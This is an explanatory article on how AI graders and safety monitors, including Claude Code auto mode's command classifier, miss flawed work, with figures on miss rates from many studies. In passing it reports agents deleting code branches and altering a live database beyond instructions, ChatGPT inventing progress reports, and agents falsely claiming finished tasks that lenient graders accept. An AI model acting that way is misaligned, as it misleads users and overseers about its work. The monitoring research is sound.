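# Leniency in AI evaluators and the base rates of failure in deployment

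## What do AI graders and monitors decide, and how are their mistakes counted?

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges an output or an action, usually one that another AI model produced. Companies and researchers rely on evaluators because AI systems now produce more answers, code and commands than people have time to read. An evaluator can mistakenly accept something flawed or object to something sound. A lenient evaluator is much more likely to make the first mistake than the second. How much that matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are flawed. Flaws are often far more common in the test sets that researchers use to measure evaluators than in the work that evaluators handle after deployment.

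The two broad types of AI evaluator are graders and monitors. A grader scores finished work; papers also call it a verifier or a large language model (LLM) judge. A monitor watches a running system and flags or blocks unsafe behaviour.

### Four jobs for an evaluator

The simplest job for an AI grader is marking an exam. One model may write "35" and another "the answer is 35", and a program that compares text character by character would treat these as different answers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on exam questions, therefore gives GPT-5 both the model's answer and the official one, and asks it to mark the model's answer correct or incorrect.

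Deciding whether to accept an agent's finished task is harder, because there may be no official answer. An agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user can type a goal such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. The agent continues working if the verdict is "not yet met" and stops if it is "met". The second model runs no commands and opens no files, so it cannot catch a failure that doesn't appear in the conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes another product, in which a grader checks the output against a written rubric in a context separate from the agent's reasoning.

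A monitor can also block an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. The company had logged incidents in which an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, or tried to alter the structure of a live database. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

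The last job is reading logs after the fact. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI runs AI judges over past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings permit it. The judges look for places where the user's mood worsens and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Each issue gets a severity score from 0 to 7. In one conversation, ChatGPT said it would work in the background, then made up progress reports while the user waited for hours.

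To turn a score like that into a decision, someone must choose a threshold, the score at which an item gets a second look. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight models on checking whether sources support the claims that cite them, and counts any score of 0.5 or higher as a pass. Once a threshold is set, each of these jobs ends in either accepting an item or flagging it.

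### The four outcomes

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 items, of which 200 are flawed.

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | 120 (caught) | 80 (missed) | 200 |
| Sound item | 40 (false alarms) | 760 (rightly accepted) | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
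|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of flawed items that the evaluator accepts | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Recall | Share of flawed items that it flags; one minus the miss rate | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound items that it flags | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly flawed | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 |

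This evaluator is lenient. It accepts 40% of flawed items (its miss rate) and rejects only 5% of sound ones (its false alarm rate). A miss rate well above the false alarm rate is a leniency asymmetry. Accuracy alone doesn't show this asymmetry. The evaluator is right on 880 of 1,000 items, or 88%, but accepting every item would score 80% because 80% of the items are sound.

The miss rate and the false alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the outcome table. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they change with the base rate even when the evaluator stays the same.

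An error percentage depends on which answers it is divided by. *KCSAT-ML* compares GPT-5's verdicts with fixed rules on 70,431 answers that the rules could also mark. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rules marked wrong and rejected 132 that they marked right. The paper reports these errors as 0.50% and 0.19% of all answers and interprets them as showing no systematic tendency either way. But a miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and a false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. If a fifth of the answers had been wrong, the miss rate would be 2.5% and the false alarm rate 0.23%. Both would be small, but the miss rate would be about ten times the false alarm rate.

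### Which class is "positive"?

Researchers disagree about which class to call positive, and the choice reverses the meaning of nearly every term. The engineers behind auto mode call the dangerous command positive, so their false positive is a harmless command that the classifier blocks. Many papers on graders call the correct answer positive instead. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that check whether an agent completed a task on the web, and its false positive is a failed task that the grader accepts.

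From here on, a flaw is the positive class, and figures from papers that use the opposite convention are converted to match. If a paper treats "correct" as the positive class, its false positive rate is reported here as the miss rate, its false negative rate as the false alarm rate, and its true negative rate as recall.

The conversion can change how a result looks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on faulty student programs and found true positive rates mostly above 96% and true negative rates typically below 25%. In terms of flaws, the models rarely objected to good feedback but typically missed more than 75% of the bad feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad.

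*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) instead counts acceptable merged code as positive, and reports 100% precision and 64.6% recall for a grader. The grader accepted no bad code but rejected 64 acceptable merges. With the flaw as positive, its recall is 100% and its precision is about 63%. A reader who assumed the reported figures treated the flaw as positive would wrongly conclude that the grader missed a third of the bad code.

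*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, also used a strict grader. Human raters judged 28.0% of the answers incorrect. The grader accepted some of these, amounting to 0.9% of all answers, so its miss rate was about 3%. It also rejected some of the 72.0% that the humans judged correct, amounting to 10.8% of all answers, which is a false alarm rate of 15%. Since graders aren't always lenient, leniency has to be measured for each evaluator and task.

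F1 needs the same care because it describes one chosen class, and a score is ambiguous if that class isn't named. In the example of 1,000 items, F1 is 0.67 for flawed items and 0.93 for sound items, computed from the same four counts. Some papers report the average of the two, called macro-F1, which here would be 0.80.

"Sensitivity" is even more ambiguous. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of correct answers that a grader accepts. A paper that treats flaws as the positive class would use it for the share of flaws that the grader catches, and signal detection theory uses it for a third quantity.

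Counting flaws as positive focuses the measurement on the rare and important class. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to test whether AI models can find faulty items in BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, but 5.5% were flawed, so the panel could have caught at most 31% of the flaws even if every flag had been right. It still agreed with the benchmark's labels nearly all the time, because most of them were good.

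### Separation and threshold

Two evaluators can have the same miss rate for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, describes an evaluator by two separate properties. The first is how far apart its scores for flawed and sound items are, and the second is the threshold it uses to decide whether to accept or flag an item.

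In a simple model, an evaluator gives each item a suspicion score. The scores of sound items form one bell curve, and those of flawed items form a second, overlapping curve centred at a higher score. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The evaluator flags every item that scores above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that score below the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that score above it.

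| Evaluator | d′ | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average sound item | Miss rate | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.3 | 1.65 | 5% | 5% | 0.99 |
| High threshold | 3.3 | 3.05 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Poor separation | 1.9 | 1.65 | 40% | 5% | 0.91 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so two evaluators with the same AUROC can differ greatly in leniency.

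The evaluator with the high threshold distinguishes good work from bad very well but requires too much evidence before it flags a problem. Lowering its threshold to 1.65 fixes this. The evaluator with poor separation matches the example of 1,000 items. Changing its threshold can't fix it, because cutting its misses to 5% would mean flagging about 40% of sound work. It needs a better model or more evidence.

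Both properties can be calculated from recall and the false alarm rate if the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Then d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate), and the criterion, c, is −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. It is positive when the evaluator leans towards accepting and negative when it leans towards flagging. Both lenient evaluators in the table have a positive c (1.4 and 0.7), so c has to be read together with d′.

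*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both d′ and the criterion by having five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and the evaluators could always see the review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant appeared to give of its own checking. In the condition where reviews carried no restaurant names, accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the most elaborate one. The evaluators had not become less able to tell good recommendations from flawed ones, since recall stayed at 99% or above and d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell because the criterion shifted from −0.94 to −1.58 and the false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. The experiment used only 19 tasks, with flaws in plain sight, so it leaves open how evaluators treat errors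 that are hard to find.

A grader's ability to separate successes from failures (d′) and its threshold for rejecting (c) often change together. Rosset and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o model in WebVoyager, an existing grader for web tasks, with the stronger GPT-5.2. On one of their two test sets, the miss rate fell from 45% to 10%, while the false alarm rate rose from 24% to 44%. Those rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.4 and c fell from 0.3 to −0.6. The new model separated successes from failures better, but a good part of the fall in misses came from its greater readiness to reject.

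There isn't always a setting that changes only the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would do so. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature also changed separation.

### Who notices a mistake

A false alarm directly affects a person, such as a user who sees a command blocked or a reviewer who has to spend time on correct work that was sent back. Chen and colleagues point out that an evaluator with many false alarms returns work to the people it was supposed to relieve. But the burden can be small. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually retries once and finds another route, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

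When a grader or monitor misses a failure, a wrong answer counts as right, an unfinished task is closed, or an unsafe command runs. People find out only if the damage surfaces later or someone goes back and checks. The damage can range from a slightly inflated benchmark score to a deleted database. Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, so no single threshold suits every job.

Having a person review each command does not make misses much more visible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and 86% approved it. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands.

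The difference in visibility also affects what a company can measure. Auto mode first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, measured on just 52 examples. Those examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

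## Do AI evaluators accept more flawed work than they should?

On most tasks that researchers have checked, AI evaluators wrongly accept flawed items at a higher rate than they wrongly reject sound ones. The gap is widest when an evaluator has to find the flaw on its own, and some models show the reverse pattern. Whether evaluators accept more than they *should* is a separate question, because "lenient" can mean three different things.

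### Three meanings of "lenient"

An evaluator has a leniency asymmetry if its miss rate is well above its false alarm rate. It has an inflated pass rate if it accepts more items than are sound. It has a lax threshold if flagging more items would prevent more harm than the extra false alarms would cause.

Suppose the evaluator from the previous section's example, with its 40% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate, judges 2,000 items, of which 5% are flawed. It catches 60 of the 100 flawed items and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. In total it flags 155 items, or 7.75%, although only 5% are flawed. The evaluator's pass rate is therefore too low despite its large leniency asymmetry.

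The same evaluator can also inflate the pass rate, if flaws are more common:

| Share of items that are flawed | Share the evaluator flags | Error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.75% | 2.75 points too low |
| 11.1% | 11.1% | None |
| 20% | 16% | 4 points too high |
| 50% | 32.5% | 17.5 points too high |

This evaluator greatly overstates the quality of the work on a balanced benchmark and slightly understates it in a deployment with few failures.

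Whether the threshold is too lax depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is too strict, because the evaluator makes 135 errors and would make only 100 by accepting everything. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is too lax. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, a stricter threshold would then roughly halve the total harm by cutting misses from 40 to 5, even though false alarms would rise from 95 to 760.

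Most studies of leniency measure the asymmetry or something close to it, because that requires only a set of labelled items. Pass rates and the consequences of errors depend on where someone uses the evaluator.

### When the evaluator has to find the flaw

In Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, most AI graders missed over 75% of the flawed feedback but rejected under 4% of the sound feedback. Fourteen models each corrected 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and commented on the mistakes. Each model then graded the comments from all 14. Human experts labelled almost 6,000 comments from six of the models, counting a comment as flawed if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

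The graders often missed the same flaws. More than a quarter of the flawed comments got past all 14 graders, so no vote among them could have caught those.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest grader, mainly because it used a lower threshold for flagging. It caught 53.5% of the flawed comments but rejected 16.2% of the sound ones. It wasn't clearly better at telling the two apart, since its d′ of about 1.1 is the same as that of a grader that catches 25% of flaws and rejects 4% of sound comments.

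Only about 7.5% of the comments were flawed, so the flaws that graders missed inflated pass rates only a little. A grader that misses 75% of flaws and rejects 4% of sound comments would overstate the share of sound comments by about two points. The largest error by any single grader was an underestimate, in which the grader passed 75.2% of the comments from the model Qwen Coder Plus when 92.8% were sound.

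Jain and colleagues tried two ways to better estimate the quality of each model's comments. One was to combine the 14 graders' votes. With majority voting, the worst error across the six labelled models was 14.8 points. Much of that came from missing or malformed verdicts, which made up 9.7% of all verdicts. Repairing most of these reduced the worst error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four graders call it flawed, reduced it further to 2.8 points. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

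The veto improved the accuracy of the overall pass rate much more than the detection of flaws. It still missed 69% of the flawed comments, compared with 81% for majority voting, and it rejected 4.5% of the sound ones. Because sound comments were about twelve times as common as flawed ones, these wrong rejections nearly offset the missed flaws in the overall pass rate.

The other remedy was a regression that estimates the graders' error rates and corrects for them. It starts from a simple identity for each pair of a model that writes comments and a model that grades them:

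share accepted = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × m

Here q is the share of the writer's comments that are sound, f is the grader's false alarm rate, and m is its miss rate. Fourteen writers and 14 graders give 196 of these equations, with 42 unknowns. An algorithm searches for the values that fit best, and human labels for some of the writers constrain the estimates.

Without human labels, the worst error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate could mean that the comments were good or that the graders were lenient. Labels for one writer made the method as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five cut the worst error to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every writer. It also corrects only the total, so it can't show which accepted comments are flawed.

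In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models to judge whether an agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. The models graded 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of which had failed. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The models saw the task, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, but couldn't open the files or apps to check.

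The researchers plotted each grader on what they call a strict–lenient plane, with the share of failed runs it caught on one axis and the share of successful runs it accepted on the other. A grader on the diagonal misses failures and rejects successes at equal rates. Of the 27 graders, 23 missed failures at a higher rate than they rejected successes. On average, they missed 23% of the failures and rejected 7% of the successes.

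The researchers also built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones that had divided the human annotators. About 70% of these had failed.

| Grader | Miss rate, all runs | False alarm rate, all runs | Miss rate, hard runs | False alarm rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
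| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |

Opus 4.8 was the most accurate grader on both sets, but its advantage over Sonnet 4.6 seems to come from a lower threshold for calling a run a failure. Sonnet separated successes from failures at least as well, with a d′ of about 2.8 on the full set and 1.2 on the hard set, compared with about 2.6 and 1.0 for Opus. Sonnet's higher threshold lowers accuracy on a set where most runs failed.

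Over-accepts outnumbered over-rejects by about three to one across the graders, and by about two to one for the strongest. This is partly because the runs included more failures than successes. Opus 4.8 made about 64 over-accepts and 39 over-rejects, but its miss rate was only slightly above its false alarm rate.

In two-thirds of all errors, the grader passed a task that the agent hadn't finished. Sun and colleagues report that this mistake made up at least 48% of every grader's errors, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, since most of their errors were wrong rejections.

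To find out what the graders relied on, the researchers changed one part of the input at a time. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and cut accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Changing which screenshots the graders saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts. This is no more than chance variation, since rerunning the same grader on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9%. The researchers conclude that graders rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and so accept the account of an agent that wrongly claims to have finished.

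This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers removed all of the text but only swapped some screenshots for others, so the comparison is uneven. When they removed the reasoning and kept the list of actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Much of the useful text was therefore a record of what the agent did rather than its claims about how things went.

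Leniency isn't inherent to AI graders. Sun and colleagues trained their own grader partly to resist false claims of success, and the larger version had a miss rate of 13.8% and a false alarm rate of 15.0%.

Leniency does not always inflate the pass rate. Sonnet 4.6 passed about 53% of the runs in the full set, although only 43% had succeeded. If its error rates stayed the same in a deployment where 95% of runs succeeded, it would pass about 94%, which is slightly too few.

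### When the evaluator has the right answer

Grading is easier with a reference answer, and AI evaluators then lean less toward leniency. In an early report of leniency, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark answers to trivia questions against reference answers. They concluded that the models tend to answer "correct" when in doubt, a conclusion that depends on a simple model of guessing. But the graders that agreed best with humans wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted.

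Like the graders of computer-use agents, those graders often missed incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%.

Newer models make few mistakes when grading answers with the official answer in front of them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 grader designs, which combined ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The graders marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, and saw the official answer each time. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the least accurate design reached 92.7%.

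Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are wrong acceptances. It was 68% overall and above half for seven of the ten models. Unlike a miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, this figure depends on how many of the answers were wrong. If 80% of them had been wrong, a leniency of 68% would mean that graders rejected correct answers at nearly twice the rate at which they accepted wrong ones.

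The largest differences in leniency appeared on 124 "near-agreement" items, where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, gave the same verdict. On these items, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance (100% leniency), while every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b was a wrong rejection (0% leniency).

Some of those percentages rest on very few mistakes. GPT-5.5 made five errors in 744 verdicts on the near-agreement items. Across all 600 items, 69% of its errors were wrong acceptances. The evidence is firmer for GPT-5.6 Terra, which made 57 errors on the near-agreement items, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which made 214 errors across the full set, 97% of them wrong acceptances. The answers came from another Gemini model, so the researchers suggest that Flash may have favoured answers from its own model family.

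The prompt also affected how lenient the graders were. With a minimal prompt, 81% of errors were wrong acceptances, compared with 52% for a long prompt with detailed instructions and examples. The long prompt led to about 80 fewer wrong acceptances but 150 more wrong rejections, so accuracy fell slightly.

The researchers' labeling method could hide some leniency. If at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their verdict became the official label, and people labeled only the other 47 items. Any mistake that nearly all the designs shared would therefore count as correct. The 47 items that people labeled produced 79% of all errors, and 78% of the errors on those items were wrong acceptances.

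### When the evaluator judges harm

Models differ most in whether they are too lenient or too strict when the flaw they are judging is harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into a set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag each item.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
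| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

Four of these nine general-purpose models over-flagged and five under-flagged. Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1 mini separated harmful from harmless content about equally well, with d′ values of roughly 2.0 and 2.3, but Gemma leaned towards flagging and GPT-4.1 mini towards accepting. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything and separated the two poorly, with a d′ of only about 0.4.

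Some of these tendencies reverse after small changes to the prompt. Hu retested four models on three of the benchmarks after swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The swap reversed the model's tendency in four of the 12 cases, all involving Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. Rewording the instructions reversed it in only one case.

Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They all had lower false alarm rates than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses result from its narrow scope rather than leniency.

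The most lenient model can still make the fewest errors. Suppose 5% of 1,000 posts are harmful, and missing a harmful post is as bad as a false alarm. At the rates in the table, OLMo 2 would make about 120 errors and Qwen2.5 32B about 181. Accepting every post would produce only 50. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and so counts as ten errors, the totals become about 364 for OLMo 2, 220 for Qwen2.5 32B and 500 for accepting everything. OLMo 2's threshold is therefore too lax only in the second case.

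Leniency is harder to define when people disagree about the standard. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and labelled the answers, marking an answer as misaligned if, for example, it supported heavier policing of some neighbourhoods on the basis of crime statistics. A model that accepts such an answer may have missed a problem, or may be applying a different standard.

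| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Leniency score on borderline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.2% | 11.2% | −24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0% | 8.6% | −10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.9% | 6.8% | +5.8 |
| Fanar | 74.3% | 0.9% | +81.6 |

These figures are for a prompt that named the relevant principles but gave no examples. Three judges missed violations more often than they objected to acceptable answers. GPT-4o mini's two error rates were nearly equal. Raad and colleagues describe it as the exception because it made more false alarms than misses, 252 against 112, but there were about twice as many acceptable answers as violations. When the researchers added four examples to the prompt, GPT-4o mini's miss rate rose to 11.7% and its false alarm rate fell to 9.5%.

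GPT-4o mini does look strict on the 711 answers that the human annotators rated only partly aligned. For these answers, the leniency score in the table is the percentage that a judge rated aligned minus the percentage it rated misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Flash also leaned strict on them, although it was lenient on the clear cases. Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, was extremely lenient on both, but its safety filter blocked about a third of the clear cases, violations more often than acceptable answers.

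### How general is the lean?

| Study | Task | What the evaluator sees | Models leaning lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Comments on student code | The program and a proposed correction | 14 of 14 |
| Sun and colleagues | Computer-use runs | The agent's text and five screenshots | 23 of 27 |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Exam answers | The official answer | 7 of 10, by share of errors |
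| Raad and colleagues | Respect for human rights | The answer and a list of principles | 3 of 4 |
| Hu | Harmful content | The content itself | 5 of 9 general-purpose models |

AI evaluators lean towards accepting flawed work most consistently when they have to work out whether something is wrong. The lean is weaker or mixed when they have a reference answer or when the possible harm is visible in the text. The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this pattern, since its evaluators could always see the evidence of a problem and leaned heavily towards flagging. But the studies used different models and standards for what counts as a flaw, so they can't show that having to search for flaws causes the leniency.

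More accurate graders tend to be less lenient, at least on computer-use runs. The four most accurate graders in that study missed 11–14% of failures, and the four least accurate missed 34–54%.

A model's strictness or leniency sometimes carries over from one task to another. GPT-5.2 was strict with computer-use runs and with the web tasks that Rosset and colleagues used it to grade. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also strict with computer-use runs, but when it graded exam answers, 59% of its errors were accepting wrong answers.

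Whether an evaluator is lenient or strict can also change between model versions from the same company. On computer-use runs, GPT-4o was lenient, GPT-5.2 was strict, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly balanced and GPT-5.5 was slightly lenient. A team that updates the model behind its evaluator therefore needs to measure both error rates again, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

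## Why would an evaluator lean towards accepting?

An evaluator that can't tell good work from bad will more often accept bad work and reject good work. If most of its mistakes are wrong acceptances, something must also make it lean towards accepting when it is in doubt. Researchers have proposed several possible causes and tested most of them by changing one thing the evaluator sees. There is fairly good evidence that instructions and examples can create or remove a lean. The evidence that evaluators accept any answer to a problem they couldn't have solved themselves is weaker than one might expect.

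### Guessing when unsure

Thakur and colleagues used a guessing model in which a grader applies the marking criteria and reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, marking any answer "correct" with probability P₊.

A flawed answer gets through only if the grader guesses and the guess is "correct". The grader rejects a sound answer only if it guesses and the guess is "incorrect". With m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, this gives:

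m = (1 − P_c) × P₊

f = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

Adding the two equations gives P_c = 1 − m − f, and dividing the first by the sum gives P₊ = m / (m + f).

The evaluator from the first section has a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a P_c of 0.55 and a P₊ of about 0.89. Of 200 flawed items, it would judge 110 on their merits and guess on the other 90, accepting 80 of them. Of 800 sound items, it would guess on 360 and reject 40 of them. These match the 80 misses and 40 false alarms in the original table.

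Ten of the 11 graders in the study had a P₊ above 0.5. The exception, at 0.19, was JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for grading. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, which imply a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. Because about 70% of the answers were right, it wrongly rejected roughly as many answers as it wrongly accepted, despite the higher miss rate.

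This model can't fail to fit, because it turns two observed rates into two parameters. Any evaluator that misses errors at a higher rate than it flags correct answers gets a P₊ above 0.5, whether or not it guesses. The first section's evaluator with a high threshold never guesses, but the formulas would describe it as guessing on 40% of items and almost always saying "correct" when it does. Thakur and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between P_c and Scott's pi, a measure of agreement with humans that corrects for chance. Both numbers are calculated from the same verdicts and rise with agreement, so they would correlate closely even without any guessing.

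Some of the leniency could also come from a difference in standards rather than from uncertainty about the answer. The graders often accepted incomplete answers, which the human markers had a written rule to reject. The graders' standard prompt didn't include this rule, so they only had to judge whether the response was correct given the references.

### Could the evaluator have solved the task?

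If evaluators accept what they can't work out, they should miss more flaws on harder problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested this with 15 models that each solved problems and graded solutions without a reference answer. It used roughly 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

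As problems got harder, graders rejected more correct answers (false alarms), but misses did not consistently increase. In the guessing model, this means P₊ fell, which is the opposite of accepting when in doubt. One plausible reason is that a grader tries to solve the problem, gets a different answer and marks the correct one wrong.

Graders were much more likely to miss mistakes in answers written by strong models than in those written by weak ones. A grader's own problem-solving ability also helped, mainly on problems of medium difficulty. Extra ability made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain level. All the models except GPT-4o were open-weight with at most 72 billion parameters, so current graders may behave differently.

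An evaluator's ability still affects how well it separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation across tasks between how accurately models solve problems and how accurately they check solutions. Some tasks, though, are easier to check than the difficulty of solving them suggests. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires going through the rows, columns and boxes.

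*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful comparison for very hard mathematics. Three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts were right more often than the steps were. A grader that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so the models did better than such a grader. The comparison doesn't show how many faulty steps they missed.

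### What a reference answer changes

If an evaluator leans towards accepting because it can't solve the problem itself, giving it a worked solution should remove the lean. Mathematical proofs are a good test of this because a proof can look convincing and still fail at one step.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then scored the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows how many points above or below the experts each model scored the proofs on average.

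| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without help, all six models graded proofs too generously. Giving them a reference solution reduced this somewhat, and giving them a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points, reduced it much more. With both, all six were more generous than with the marking scheme alone. So although the graders were helped a little by knowing how to solve the problem, they mostly needed a rule for how much credit an incomplete proof deserves.

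Some of the apparent generosity may be inaccuracy. Without help, o3 over-scored the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average, but it gave the strongest proofs 0.8 points less than it did with help. A grader that can't tell good proofs from bad will tend to give scores near the middle of the scale. The average proof scored below the middle in every competition, so this tendency looks like leniency. The experts used the same marking schemes as the models, and when Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its agreement with the experts fell. This suggests that part of the benefit of help came from sharing the experts' conventions.

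Some newer models are still too lenient. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 flawed proofs, made by planting errors in correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and graded every proof 16 times. Its most common grade counted as its verdict. On average, Kimi K2.5 over-scored by 2.2 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-scored by 0.6. The flawed proofs copied much of the reference solution, so comparing them with it may have made them look better than they were.

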